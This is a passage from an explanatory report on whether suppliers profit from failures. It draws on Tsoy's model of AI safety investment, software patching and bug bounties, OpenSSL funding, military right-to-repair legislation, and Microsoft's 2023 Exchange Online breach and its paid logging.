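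That reason is stronger when the warranty covers more of the failures. If 40 percent of the failures in the worked example happen before the warranty expires, the supplier saves $2 million on those repairs but loses $1.8 million of margin on the later ones. That leaves a gain of $200,000 from a redesign that costs $2 million. The warranty has to cover 62.5 percent of the failures for the redesign to pay for itself, assuming buyers do not pay more for the better machine.

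Most warranties also exclude the buyer's downtime, as the flat fee does. Suppliers have a fair reason to limit cover, since owners may treat a machine badly if repairs are free, a form of moral hazard. A supplier may therefore offer a short warranty because it doubts its product or because it expects customers to misuse it, and a buyer can't easily tell which.

### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

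Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies similar reasoning to AI. In his model one company provides a language model to several firms that compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The chatbot may give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine, and the provider bears none of it. The companies act in this order:

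1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training for the shared model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

The provider's training helps every firm, although less of its data transfers to each firm's task than if the firm had collected the data itself. A firm's own training helps only that firm. More training makes accidents less frequent, but each further increase has a smaller effect.

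Each firm bargains with the provider over how to divide the gain from their deal, treating the other deals as settled. The provider's share depends on its bargaining power. Firms gain more from access to a safer model and will pay more for it, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing directly. Tsoy finds that investment does not change if the law splits the same accident costs between the provider and the firms, because the access fees rise to match.

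Each firm tops up the provider's training until it reaches a target level, and adds nothing if the provider has already reached it. Below the target, extra work by the provider saves the firms money but prevents no accidents. The target is

target = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b is the accident cost that training can reduce, β measures how quickly training reduces it, λ is the price of a unit of training data, and A is how much a firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises. Competition makes A large, because a firm with lower accident costs takes customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain to the firm but not to the industry. With five firms selling close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, his formulas put the target at nearly twice the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit.

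The same formulas put it about 9 percent above the best level for market welfare (industry profit plus the benefit to consumers). That measure leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, so the firms may still be spending too little from the public's point of view. Competition doesn't always raise safety in the model, because adding firms reduces each one's profit and lowers its safety target.

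The provider may invest too little in safety because it pays the full cost and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it could spend $1 million on training that saves ten firms $150,000 each. If it has half the bargaining power and charges subscriptions, its fees rise by a combined $750,000, so it declines. The firms would gain by paying the remaining $250,000 together, but each bargains alone, after the provider has chosen. Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more under subscription fees than under fees per token, which raise the firms' cost per sale and so reduce how much they produce.

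In his sketch of that case, rivalry among providers gives each firm a better alternative, which lowers fees but does not change safety investment. Freely downloadable models generally lower total safety investment, because no provider then does safety work that all the firms share.

Tsoy derives his results mathematically, not from data on what AI companies earn when their systems err. The results cover frequent, low-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and exclude catastrophic risks. He also assumes that the firms are alike and that access to the model does not let one firm drive out the others.

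The model includes no revenue from failures. The number of tokens a firm buys depends on how much it produces, so an error never leads to a second, paid attempt. If the model included paid retries and firms could predict how many they would need, they would bargain the fee down to offset the expected retries, as the informed machine buyer does. If they learned this only after building their business around one provider's AI model, they would be closer to CSC's position with its Kodak equipment.

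## The view that paid repair and monitoring make systems safer

A third view welcomes repair income, which the first two treat as a possible threat to good design. Complex systems always ship with some faults, so somebody has to keep finding and fixing them after the sale, and few people will do that for years without pay. Weapons makers defend their repair business on similar grounds, but the argument is strongest for software, because a supplier can send the same fix to every customer at almost no extra cost.

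Testing before release can't replace repair and monitoring afterwards, because testers can't reproduce everything that users and attackers will try. Each extra week of testing also usually finds fewer faults than the week before, so a vendor that waited until no faults remained would never release anything.

### Sell first, fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), a working paper that became a journal article in 2006, models a software firm that decides when to release a product and how much to spend on patching it. The firm pays once to write a patch, however many customers install it, whereas a car maker pays for each car it repairs in a recall. Having more customers therefore lowers the cost of the patch per customer and gives the firm more reason to release early with more bugs. A firm that invests more in patching can also enter the market sooner.

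For example, suppose a firm could remove a fault by delaying release for a month, and the delay would cost each customer $3 in lost use. If the firm releases at once, the fault costs each customer $1 before the patch arrives, and the firm spends $200,000 more fixing it than it would have before release. Early release saves each customer $2 overall, so with more than 100,000 customers, their total savings exceed the firm's extra cost.

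Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society, although one might expect firms to release too early. A monopolist sells to fewer people to keep its price up, so it spreads the cost of a patch over fewer customers. Suppose 150,000 people should have the product in the example, but the monopolist sells to 75,000. Early release would be worth $300,000 to the larger group, which is more than the extra cost of the patch. It is worth only $150,000 to the monopolist's customers, which is less than that cost, so the monopolist waits. When two firms compete, the one with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but its customers can use it sooner and get better support.

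A firm can still release too early if it ignores some of the harm. Suppose attackers use the fault to take over customers' computers and attack outsiders, doing them $4 of harm per customer. Early release then does $5 of harm per customer for $3 of benefit, but a firm with more than 100,000 customers still profits from it because the outsiders don't pay for the software. The firm also has too strong an incentive to release early if customers don't know about the fault, because they pay for the extra month of use without deducting the $1. Early release then becomes profitable at about 67,000 customers.

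Patches also have to reach the people who need them. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* (2011) concluded that releasing patches can benefit society if customers can install them cheaply or the vendor can develop them cheaply.

Making the vendor bear more of the cost of faults does not always lead to a better first release. *Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 research note, compared vendors that sell software for customers to run with vendors that run it for them and bear more of the cost of defects. The vendor that runs the software does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller share of them. In the small model of the supplier's choice, by contrast, a higher loss per failure (l) always increases robustness, but that model leaves out release timing.

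### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that many websites use to secure their connections. The Heartbleed flaw, disclosed in April 2014, let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in the released code for about two years.

The OpenSSL library had 11 developers, most of them volunteers, and only one worked on it full time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* (2014). The foundation that raised money for it had received $2,000 in donations the previous year. According to an article in acmqueue, a programming magazine, this would pay for about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

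The foundation did earn money from companies. Steve Marquess, who handled its finances, wrote that it sold support contracts and consulted at hourly and fixed rates (*economics of free software*, 2014, a blog's reprint of his post). But this income was under $1 million a year and paid for work that particular companies wanted, according to a report on KAZU (2014), a Californian public radio station.

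Marquess thought OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers who did not have to look for commercial work. At an illustrative $200,000 each, they would have cost $1.2 million a year, or $1,200 for each company in the Fortune 1000. But any company could use the library without contributing, so each had a reason to let the others pay.

Heartbleed is good evidence that removing suppliers' revenue from failures is not enough to make a system robust. OpenSSL's developers gained nothing from leaving the flaw in place, and it stayed there because too few people had the time to look. Nobody can know, however, whether six developers would have caught it.

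According to the acmqueue article, "IT security is a game you can win only by losing first." After the failure, companies including Google, Amazon and Facebook committed more than $3 million to a new fund for small open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use.

### Who pays for maintenance now

Two organisations now employ people to maintain OpenSSL. OpenSSL Corporation (2026) earned all its 2025 revenue from commercial support contracts and roughly broke even. It has 21 staff and an 86 percent renewal rate. The OpenSSL Foundation (2024) relies on sponsors such as Bloomberg and Microsoft, and the security programme Alpha-Omega paid for an audit of the code.

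According to OpenSSL's statistics for 2025, the two organisations wrote 49.9 percent of the changes developers submitted and did 71.8 percent of the reviews. Reviewing catches other people's mistakes but attracts few volunteers, and individuals without a listed employer did only 2.2 percent of it. The Corporation wrote 63.5 percent of the two organisations' changes. Its customers buy support because the software might fail, so their payments now fund much of the upkeep of code that everyone can use for free.

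Other projects have less money for the work they do. The programming language PHP runs nearly 70 percent of websites, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), which argued for funding such projects after many sites went down in October 2026. The PHP Foundation had 11 contracted developers at the end of 2025, some of them part-time. *The PHP Foundation Impact and Transparency Report 2025* (Barron, 2026) credits the foundation with about 42 percent of the changes to the core of the language that year. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, lists $663,248 in awards to 14 technical projects, an average of about $47,000 each.

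AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check and fix them. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in security grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, some of which also sell security products. AWS said that AI models were starting to find bugs faster than human researchers, and cited more than 500 serious flaws that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found in open-source software. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that AI coding tools also give maintainers more changes to review.

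*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. If a company donates money or an AI tool for finding flaws but doesn't pay for repairs, maintainers can end up with a longer list of flaws and no more time to fix them.

Governments can avoid the free-rider problem because taxpayers contribute whether or not they use a particular library. Germany has a Sovereign Tech Fund for this purpose, and the Open Source Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records the organisation's support for a European version.

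### Bug bounties and the vendor's own testing

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a flaw. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, preprint 2024, journal version 2026) models how bounties affect the vendor. In the model, the vendor first chooses a release date and the size of its bounties. Ethical hackers, who report flaws, and malicious hackers, who exploit them, then decide how hard to search. Only the first to find a flaw gains from it.

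In their main case, an expert ethical hacker has a better than equal chance of finding a severe flaw first when

(r + p)/c_w > W/c_b

Here p is the bounty, r is the value of the reputation the hacker gains, and W is what an attacker expects to make from the flaw. c_w and c_b measure the search costs of ethical hackers and attackers, respectively. If AI reduces attackers' costs more than ethical hackers' costs, the right side grows by more than the left, and the vendor has to offer a larger bounty.

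When the conditions for a bounty hold, it raises the vendor's profit and makes an earlier release worthwhile. Leaving out minor flaws, the vendor's profit is roughly R(t) − K(t) × L. R(t) is the value of releasing at time t, K(t) is the chance that a severe flaw remains, and L is the vendor's expected loss if one does. Delay reduces both R and K. The vendor stops testing when

−R′(t) = −K′(t) × L

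A bounty lowers L, the vendor's expected loss from a severe flaw, because attackers find fewer of the flaws first. Suppose a successful attack would cost the vendor $20 million and attackers find half of severe flaws first, so L is $10 million. Another week of testing would cut the chance of a severe flaw from 11 to 10 percent, saving $100,000 on average, and would cost $80,000 in sales, so the vendor keeps testing. If a bounty reduces the attackers' share to 30 percent, L falls to $6 million before the cost of the bounty. The extra week would then save only $60,000, so the vendor releases without it.

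Customers may still be safer. The chance of a successful attack falls from 5 percent with the extra week of testing to 3.3 percent with the bounty. If the vendor cut testing so far that the chance of a severe flaw rose above 16.7 percent, the bounty would leave customers worse off. Gal-Or and colleagues do not claim that real vendors release earlier because of bounties. A vendor's choice would depend on whether it can check reports and send out fixes quickly. They recommend bounties as an addition to internal testing, and cite Jiang and colleagues (2012), who showed that testing after release can reduce the total number of failures even if the product starts with more bugs.

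A drawback of bounties is secrecy. Vendors usually pay only if the hacker reports the flaw privately and waits for a fix. This keeps the flaw from attackers but also from customers, who might otherwise take precautions. Gal-Or and colleagues cite evidence that public disclosure makes vendors patch faster, so a bounty can reduce the pressure on a vendor to fix the flaw.

AI-written reports have made bounties more expensive to run, because a vendor pays only for valid reports but its staff have to read all of them. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that the bounty platform Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334 percent in three weeks, and that curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of AI-written reports. Platforms and vendors have responded with measures such as requiring a working demonstration, limiting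 submissions or taking a deposit.

Oyama and colleagues added the cost of these rules, and the cost of reading reports, to Gal-Or's model. The rules discourage ethical hackers but not attackers, who never submit reports. In their numerical example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert ethical hackers from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to handle, the vendor's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3 units because attackers succeed more often. If reports are expensive enough to handle, the rules reduce the vendor's total cost, in one case from 16.8 to 15.7. The rules do the most harm to vendors with the most to lose from an attack. A vendor that can adjust its bounty freely almost never benefits from the rules, because it could discourage reports by paying less.

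The numbers are illustrative, and the model probably understates what the rules achieve because it leaves out worthless reports, which the rules are meant to stop. But it does show a cost that a platform could easily miss, since each remaining hacker wins more often even as the group finds fewer flaws.

### AI vendors with nowhere to send a report

Outside researchers can help only if the vendor accepts their reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36 percent) had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

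Vendors that addressed AI flaws accepted reports of some flaws much more often than others. The rate was 90 percent for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and 71 percent for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI system reads. It was only 27 percent for jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, and 17 percent for hallucinations, or made-up answers.

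Vendors have a reason to treat security holes and false answers differently. An engineer can close a hole that exposes customer data, but may not be able to correct one made-up answer without retraining the model, and a bounty on every such answer could be very expensive. But Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that most involved harmful or false content, which vendors were least likely to accept reports about. The survey covers written policies, so a vendor without a reporting channel may still find and fix flaws itself. But the argument that paid repair makes systems safer depends on reports reaching somebody whose job is to act on them, and over a third of these vendors had not arranged for that.

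### Paying for repair without paying for faults

The main objection to this view is that it justifies a repair budget, but not a profit that grows with the number of faults. In the redesign example, somebody has to cover the $5,000 cost of each repair, but a flat fee could also pay for any repair that the supplier's $3,000 margin makes possible.

Defenders of payment per fault can reply that a flat fee discourages the supplier from looking for faults, because finding a hidden one that might never cause a failure only creates work. Someone paid for each fault they find has a reason to search for the obscure ones.

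That is a good argument for bounties, because the hackers who collect them did not write the code and can't earn more by making it worse. But it is a poor one for paying the maker a margin on each of its own faults, since the maker controls how many there are. A buyer can pay the maker a fixed amount for upkeep and pay outsiders for each flaw they find, although the flood of AI reports shows that the buyer also needs a budget for checking what outsiders submit.

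OpenSSL Corporation's support contracts resemble the first part of this arrangement. The Corporation also can't charge as much as a supplier with locked-in customers could, because the code is public and any competent firm can repair it.

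## Does repair revenue change how military equipment is designed?

Unlike OpenSSL's users, the US military often can't hire another firm to repair a vehicle or an aircraft, because the manufacturer keeps the drawings, manuals and software. Critics say manufacturers charge too much for repairs and take too long. Some also suspect that the prospect of repair income leads companies to design equipment that breaks more often, or that nobody else can fix. There is good evidence of high prices and delays, but much less evidence about design. Most of the argument in Congress is about who may carry out repairs.

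### How suppliers earn money over a weapon's life

The Pentagon usually develops a new weapon under a cost-plus contract, because engineering costs are hard to predict, and tends to buy the finished weapons at a fixed price. It then pays for decades of support through orders for spare parts, hourly rates for technicians, cost-plus contracts for overhauls, and sometimes a performance-based contract.

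Operating and supporting equipment over those decades usually costs more than buying it. In 2024 the GAO estimated that the F-35 fighter would cost $1.58 trillion to operate and support and about $442 billion to develop and buy, so operation and support made up 78 percent of the total. Much of that 78 percent pays for fuel and military crews and never reaches the manufacturer. The estimate also covers flying until 2088. An aircraft that stays in service longer costs more to support, so a high support share can't show that a design is weak.

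Under a cost-plus contract, a supplier can earn less by making equipment more reliable, even when the fee is fixed, because negotiators usually base each new fee on the expected cost. Suppose a contractor maintains a fleet for $100 million a year and earns a fee of $8 million. A better pump cuts the cost to $80 million. The fee stays the same until the contract ends, but at the same 8 percent the next fee would be $6.4 million, or $1.6 million a year less.

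Under a time-and-materials contract, the loss is immediate. POGO (2026) listed ways manufacturers keep repair work for themselves in a June letter to Congress. Some require approved contractors to fly in, some threaten to void warranties, and some restrict technical data.

### Technical data rights

Under US law, the military's rights to technical data depend mainly on who paid for development. If the government paid for all of it, the government can use the data as it likes. If the company paid, the military can generally use the data internally but can't pass them to a rival repair firm. If both paid, they negotiate, and the usual default is "government purpose rights", which let the military share the data with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use.

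Under the statute, published on govinfo, negotiators must consider both the public interest in finding other suppliers and the interest in encouraging companies to develop products at their own expense. The rules are stricter for interfaces, the points where one component connects to another. The military gets government purpose rights in data about an interface whenever public money paid for part of the interface's development.

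The law also gives the military broad rights to the data it needs for operation and maintenance, even if the company paid for development. Those rights don't cover detailed manufacturing data. This exclusion causes much of the trouble, because a mechanic who wants to make a replacement for a broken part needs something close to that data.

The military also has to order the data, since a right to use drawings is worth little if the contract never required the company to deliver them. A programme manager has to pay for the data early, out of a tight purchase budget. If a full set cost $40 million and saved $5 million a year in repairs for 25 years, the total saving would be $125 million, but the manager would probably have moved to another job before most of it arrived. Rival bidders can undercut each other on the price of the data during the competition for the contract. Afterwards only the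 winner can sell them, and it knows how much the military would pay to avoid the repair bills.

### What the Marine Corps reported

General Bradford Gering, the Marine Corps' second-in-command, told Senator Warren in written answers that it costs $3,040.88 to replace a control panel in the driver's compartment of the Amphibious Combat Vehicle, an armoured vehicle that travels on land and water. A repair through the existing exchange contract takes about eight months. Gering wrote that a trained Marine with access to an original part could do the repair in about four hours, and that the whole cycle would take less than a month. Roll Call reported his answers in July 2026.

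The delay matters more than the price here. If a vehicle works for an average of T months between failures and then stands idle for D months, the share of the time it is available is

availability = T / (T + D)

Suppose the panel fails after every 24 months of use, the vehicle can't operate without it, and the unit has no spare. With an eight-month wait, the vehicle is available for 24 of every 32 months, or 75 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for a one-month wait. Reaching 96 percent with the eight-month wait would require a panel that lasts 192 months between failures, eight times as long. Robustness depends partly on how much harm a failure causes, so withholding repair data can make a vehicle less robust even though its design stays the same.

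Gering's other example was the antenna mast for a satellite communications terminal. The manufacturer's replacement could cost up to $5,644.37 and take more than seven months to arrive. Marines developed a mast that they can build in ten hours for $10, excluding labour and the work of developing the design. Paying someone an illustrative $50 an hour for all ten hours would raise the cost to $510.

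Both examples come from an officer who supports the change in the law and chose them to illustrate the problem. They are good evidence that long waits happen, but they don't show how common long waits are across the Marine Corps. They also include no failure rates, so they can't show whether the panel or the mast breaks more often than it should.

### Audits of spare-part prices

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed 47 spare parts that the military had bought from TransDigm, an aerospace supplier, and found excess profit, defined as anything above 15 percent, on 46 of them. Profits on those 46 parts ranged from 17 to 4,451 percent. The excess came to $16.1 million on purchases of $26.2 million, and TransDigm later refunded it.

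An October 2024 audit by the inspector general found that the Air Force had overpaid by nearly $1 million for a dozen spare parts for the C-17 cargo aircraft, which Boeing supports. The parts included lavatory soap dispensers bought at about 80 times the price of a similar commercial product. Boeing objected that the comparison ignored military specifications.

These audits concern price, and the TransDigm case is especially weak evidence about design. TransDigm grew largely by buying companies that already made aircraft parts with few or no competitors, so its pricing can't have influenced parts designed before the purchase. Its pricing could still affect whether anyone pays to improve those parts, since halving the number of replacements would also halve a very profitable line of sales.

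### The repair provisions in the 2027 defence bill

Congress is considering two sets of repair rules. According to *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions* (2026), a notice from IPO, an association of intellectual-property owners, the House version would give the military government purpose rights in all technical data and software delivered under its contracts. A contractor could keep tighter control only by proving its entitlement with "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding legal standard. The Senate version would widen the military's access to repair materials, hold contractors accountable for falsely claiming restrictions, and let the military hire other firms for repairs in wartime and contingency operations. The Senate Armed Services Committee also lists authority for troops to repair their own equipment "under urgent conditions".

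The House rule covers only data that contractors deliver, so it would do little for a programme office that never orders the drawings. The Senate provision that failed the year before addressed this problem more directly. According to Roll Call (2025), it would have barred the Pentagon from signing most contracts unless the company agreed to provide the repair data.

The Intercept (2025) attributed the removal of that provision to lobbying by contractors. Congress instead ordered the Pentagon to audit its contracts for missing data rights. A House committee spokesperson told Fox News that the audit should determine whether "a defective law or a defective contract" caused the gaps. Changing legal rights will not do much if programme offices simply forgot to order the data.

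The House committee adopted its bill in June 2026 by 44 votes to 12, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026), and the full House passed it in July by 216 to 212. A motion to take up the Senate's bill failed despite a 50–46 majority. POGO (2026) noted in September that negotiators might therefore have to work from the Senate committee's text. Negotiators were still talking in mid-November, while industry groups lobbied against the repair provisions, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The latest reports show no final agreement.

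### The industry's case

The industry's main objection is that companies would lose control of products they paid to develop. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, makes this argument in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Chamber points out that the Pentagon can already negotiate for and buy extra rights when a contract lacks them. It argues that both bills would reverse the present arrangement by presuming that the government has rights unless the contractor proves otherwise. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House committee, opposed the House provision for a similar reason.

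The burden of proof could hurt honest companies. A firm that developed a component fifteen years ago, partly with its own money, may not have accounts good enough to meet a demanding standard. The risk is greatest for a commercial company that sells mostly to civilians, because its competitors might get drawings it shared for a small military order. Government purpose rights forbid commercial use, but the company would have to detect and prove a violation.

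The argument about investment is that a company that expects to recover its development costs through parts and repairs will charge more for the original product, or invest less, if other firms can take that business. Senator Elizabeth Warren dismissed Pentagon suppliers' predictions as "unproven conjectures and self-serving projections" in a letter published by her office. She is right that the industry has an interest in making them, but some supporters of the change also have an interest in the outcome. The groups that signed POGO's June letter include associations of aircraft repair stations and car-parts companies. The car-parts association also supplied the poll cited in the letter, in which 78.9 percent of voters backed military repair.

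Manufacturers can also point to safety. If a copied antenna mast snaps, the unit loses a radio link for a while, but a copied rotor part that cracks in flight can kill the crew. A drawing may not record everything the maker knows about loads, materials and inspection. If a part fails after someone else has repaired it, investigators may struggle to tell whose work was at fault. These risks are a strong argument for controls on critical parts but a weak one for a general restriction, because military workers already do a large share of the heavy maintenance on American aircraft and ships.

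The Chamber prefers a different section of the House bill, which would create a mediation body and an intellectual-property ombudsman to settle disputes case by case. That could help a unit that needs one drawing, but the manufacturer would keep its bargaining position in other disputes.

Suppliers may well raise their bids to make up for lost repair profits, but competition for repairs can still make a redesign less expensive for the military. In the worked example, the supplier expects a $3 million margin from 1,000 repairs. If competition from other repair firms removes that margin, the supplier may add $3 million to its original price, and the military saves nothing. But the redesign then costs the supplier only $2 million instead of $5 million, because it no longer means giving up the repair margin. The military can therefore get the redesign for a smaller payment, if it knows enough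 to ask for it.

### Evidence about the design itself

The Pentagon knows much more about the equipment it buys than a farmer knows about a tractor. It writes reliability requirements, attends design reviews, tests weapons before full production and logs repairs, so a contractor would struggle to make a product deliberately flimsy without somebody noticing. A contractor could more easily neglect reliability, and the Pentagon can be partly responsible when that happens. In 2020 the GAO found that the seven weapon programmes it reviewed often did not follow the practices of companies known for reliable products, such as involving reliability engineers early. It also warned that the Pentagon's emphasis on speed could produce less reliable weapons.

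Repair revenue may still contribute to poor reliability, because a contractor that expects to sell repairs has little reason to object when a programme manager drops a reliability test to save six months. But the manager might have dropped the test even if the contractor earned nothing from repairs.

Repair income could also influence how easily others can fix a product. A designer chooses which parts a mechanic can replace separately, which connectors to use and whether the software accepts parts from other makers. These choices can also have ordinary engineering reasons. A company might seal a panel to protect its repair business, or because the vehicle has to cross open water. Researchers might find the reason in design documents, but they can't determine it from prices and waiting times.

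### Paying for protection against roadside bombs

The Pentagon spent heavily on countering improvised explosive devices (IEDs), the home-made bombs that killed many soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, without being able to judge how much protection it was buying. The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, established in 2006, paid for jammers, sensors, training and intelligence, and had received more than $18 billion by the time the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined it in 2012. The GAO found that the Pentagon had not set outcome goals for judging the spending. Later that year, the GAO counted 1,340 potentially separate counter-IED initiatives across the department, which had no complete list of them.

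Casualty figures alone could not show whether the equipment worked. Suppose insurgents plant 1,000 bombs in one year and troops find half, so 500 explode. The next year insurgents plant 2,000, and better equipment lets troops find 65 percent. Then 700 explode, and casualties probably rise although the equipment worked. Insurgents also adapted to the equipment, for instance by using pressure plates when jammers blocked radio triggers.

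The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared Army units that had received different vehicles. They found that moving from lightly protected to moderately armoured vehicles saved lives, but that the much more expensive mine-resistant trucks brought no clear further reduction in deaths. Pentagon officials disputed their findings. Michael Oates, the general who ran the counter-IED organisation, said in 2010 that troops using its best technology found about half of the bombs, while patrols with dogs and local informants found about 80 percent. The two groups may have worked in different places, so the comparison is only suggestive.

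The jammer case shows how a supplier can keep earning money from a threat when nobody measures whether its product reduces the harm. A company in such a market has less reason to spend money on a better sensor, because a worse one also sells. The jammer suppliers had not made the bombs, and the case is no evidence that they weakened their products.

### Contracts for military AI

Military AI has this measurement problem and also leaves the army dependent on the supplier. An army with the drawings for a mast can make another one, but it can't correct a model's errors in the same way without access to the model's internal parameters, its training data and the staff who understand them. The supplier can also replace the model with a new version, and tests of the old version may no longer apply.

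Large agreements deepen the dependence. In August 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with the software company Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army expected volume discounts, and one agreement is simpler to manage than 75. But the more units organise their work around one company's software, the more it will cost to leave when the agreement ends.

The Senate's 2027 bill would address some of this. The *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA*, from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes a provision that would require competition in buying AI and cloud services and favour technology from several vendors that works together. The provision would also stop contractors from using Pentagon information to train commercial products. Without that rule, a supplier could draw on data from military use, including records of its own mistakes, to improve the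 product it sells to everyone, while the military kept no equivalent asset.

The Senate committee's bill would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with testing requirements and a central repository for incident reports. It would also require an assessment of whether relying on AI erodes essential military skills. Units that forget how to do a task without the software become dependent on it, even if the contract lets them leave.

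These rules would need people to apply them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees the operational testing of weapons, including AI systems, from 94 staff to 46. He said this would remove duplication, since the services run their own tests. But an independent office has less reason than a programme manager to overlook a bad result.

The evidence so far supports a concern about lock-in and poor measurement, but it does not show that AI companies design military systems to fail. The contracts are too recent, and there is little public information on how often the systems err or what the suppliers earn when they do.

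### Data that could settle the question

The military already collects much of the data needed to test whether repair revenue affects design. Maintenance logs record failures, and contract files record payment terms and data rights. An analyst could match the two and compare the failure rates of similar parts, such as pumps or displays, when the manufacturer did and did not profit from each repair. Programme offices that buy data rights may also care more about reliability in general, so a simple comparison could mistake the effect of better management for an effect of the contract.

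A stronger test would follow the same kinds of parts before and after a change in the repair rules. Suppose failures per 1,000 operating hours fall from 10 to 7 over several years for parts that other firms become free to repair, and from 10 to 9 for parts whose manufacturers keep control of repair. The rule change would then account for roughly two of the three failures avoided, if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The audit that Congress ordered for 2026 could identify the parts in each group.

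Records of rejected design changes would be more direct evidence. Engineers submit formal proposals to change a design, and auditors could check the files on these proposals to see how often contractors or programme offices rejected a fix that would have paid for itself, and why. Auditors would also need the manufacturer's profit margin on each part, which companies guard closely. If contractors rejected fixes more often for their high-margin parts than for parts they repair at their own expense, that would be good evidence that repair revenue affects design.

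## Can buyers punish a software firm that sells protection for its own flaws?

Many large organisations run their email, documents and user accounts on Microsoft software, and would have to replace all three to leave. Critics such as Senator Ron Wyden argue that customers this dependent can't punish the company for weak security, so it can sell them extra protection against its own flaws. Others doubt that Microsoft is so safe from punishment, since it competes with Google and Amazon for cloud customers, and governments that suffer a break-in can investigate it or change what they buy.

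Suppose a hospital group would have to spend $20 million to change supplier, and weak security costs it $1.5 million a year on average. Those losses total $15 million over ten years, so the group stays. If the supplier offers a monitoring add-on for $600,000 a year that cuts the expected loss to $500,000 a year, the group buys it and is $400,000 a year better off.

The supplier could instead make the basic product safer, cutting the expected loss to $400,000 without any add-on. The group would then stop buying the add-on, because the add-on could save it at most $400,000. But the supplier could raise the basic price by up to $700,000 without leaving the group worse off, so it might earn more from safer software. However, a purchasing manager can see a new monitoring tool more easily than a drop in hidden flaws, which gives the supplier a reason to sell the tool.

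### The email break-in of 2023

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts. The hackers read the US commerce secretary's email and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

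After a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The hackers had one of these keys, created in 2016, so they could forge tokens without knowing anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the code that checks tokens let it work for business accounts too. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped that year after the process caused a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

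In mid-June, the State Department noticed the break-in through a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied the log only with a premium licence, which the department had paid for, and the department's analysts had written their own alert for unusual entries. Few of the other victims, if any, had the log.

The Commerce Department didn't have Microsoft's premium log. Microsoft told the department on June 23 that hackers had taken its data two days earlier, but records that Microsoft provided later showed that the hackers had access on June 6. Microsoft then switched on the premium log for the department, but it covered only activity from then on, because Microsoft had not collected the earlier records for customers without the licence. British investigators also lacked the logs they needed to check Microsoft's account of earlier activity.

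Microsoft had some grounds for charging. Storing detailed logs costs money, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this log closely and that smaller ones would struggle to. But customers could not have prevented this break-in with better passwords or settings, because the stolen key belonged to Microsoft. The State Department's alert also helped the other victims, which had paid nothing towards it. If each customer watching the log has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing an intrusion, twenty watchers give a 64 percent chance that at least one notices. Charging for the log reduces the number of watchers and so makes detection less likely.

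The premium licence is a clear example of protection sold separately. The board also found good evidence of neglect. It called the break-in preventable, said other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and blamed a corporate culture that gave too low a priority to security investment and risk management. It did not attribute any of this to income from security products. The outage is a better explanation than the price of logs for why Microsoft stopped replacing keys.

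### Microsoft's response

On July 19, 2023, eight days after disclosing the break-in, Microsoft announced it would give customers on standard licences the email log and more than 30 other kinds of record at no extra charge. It also doubled how long it kept standard logs, to 180 days. Microsoft worked with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, on the change. In its 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that every cloud provider's ordinary service include the logs needed to detect and investigate intrusions.

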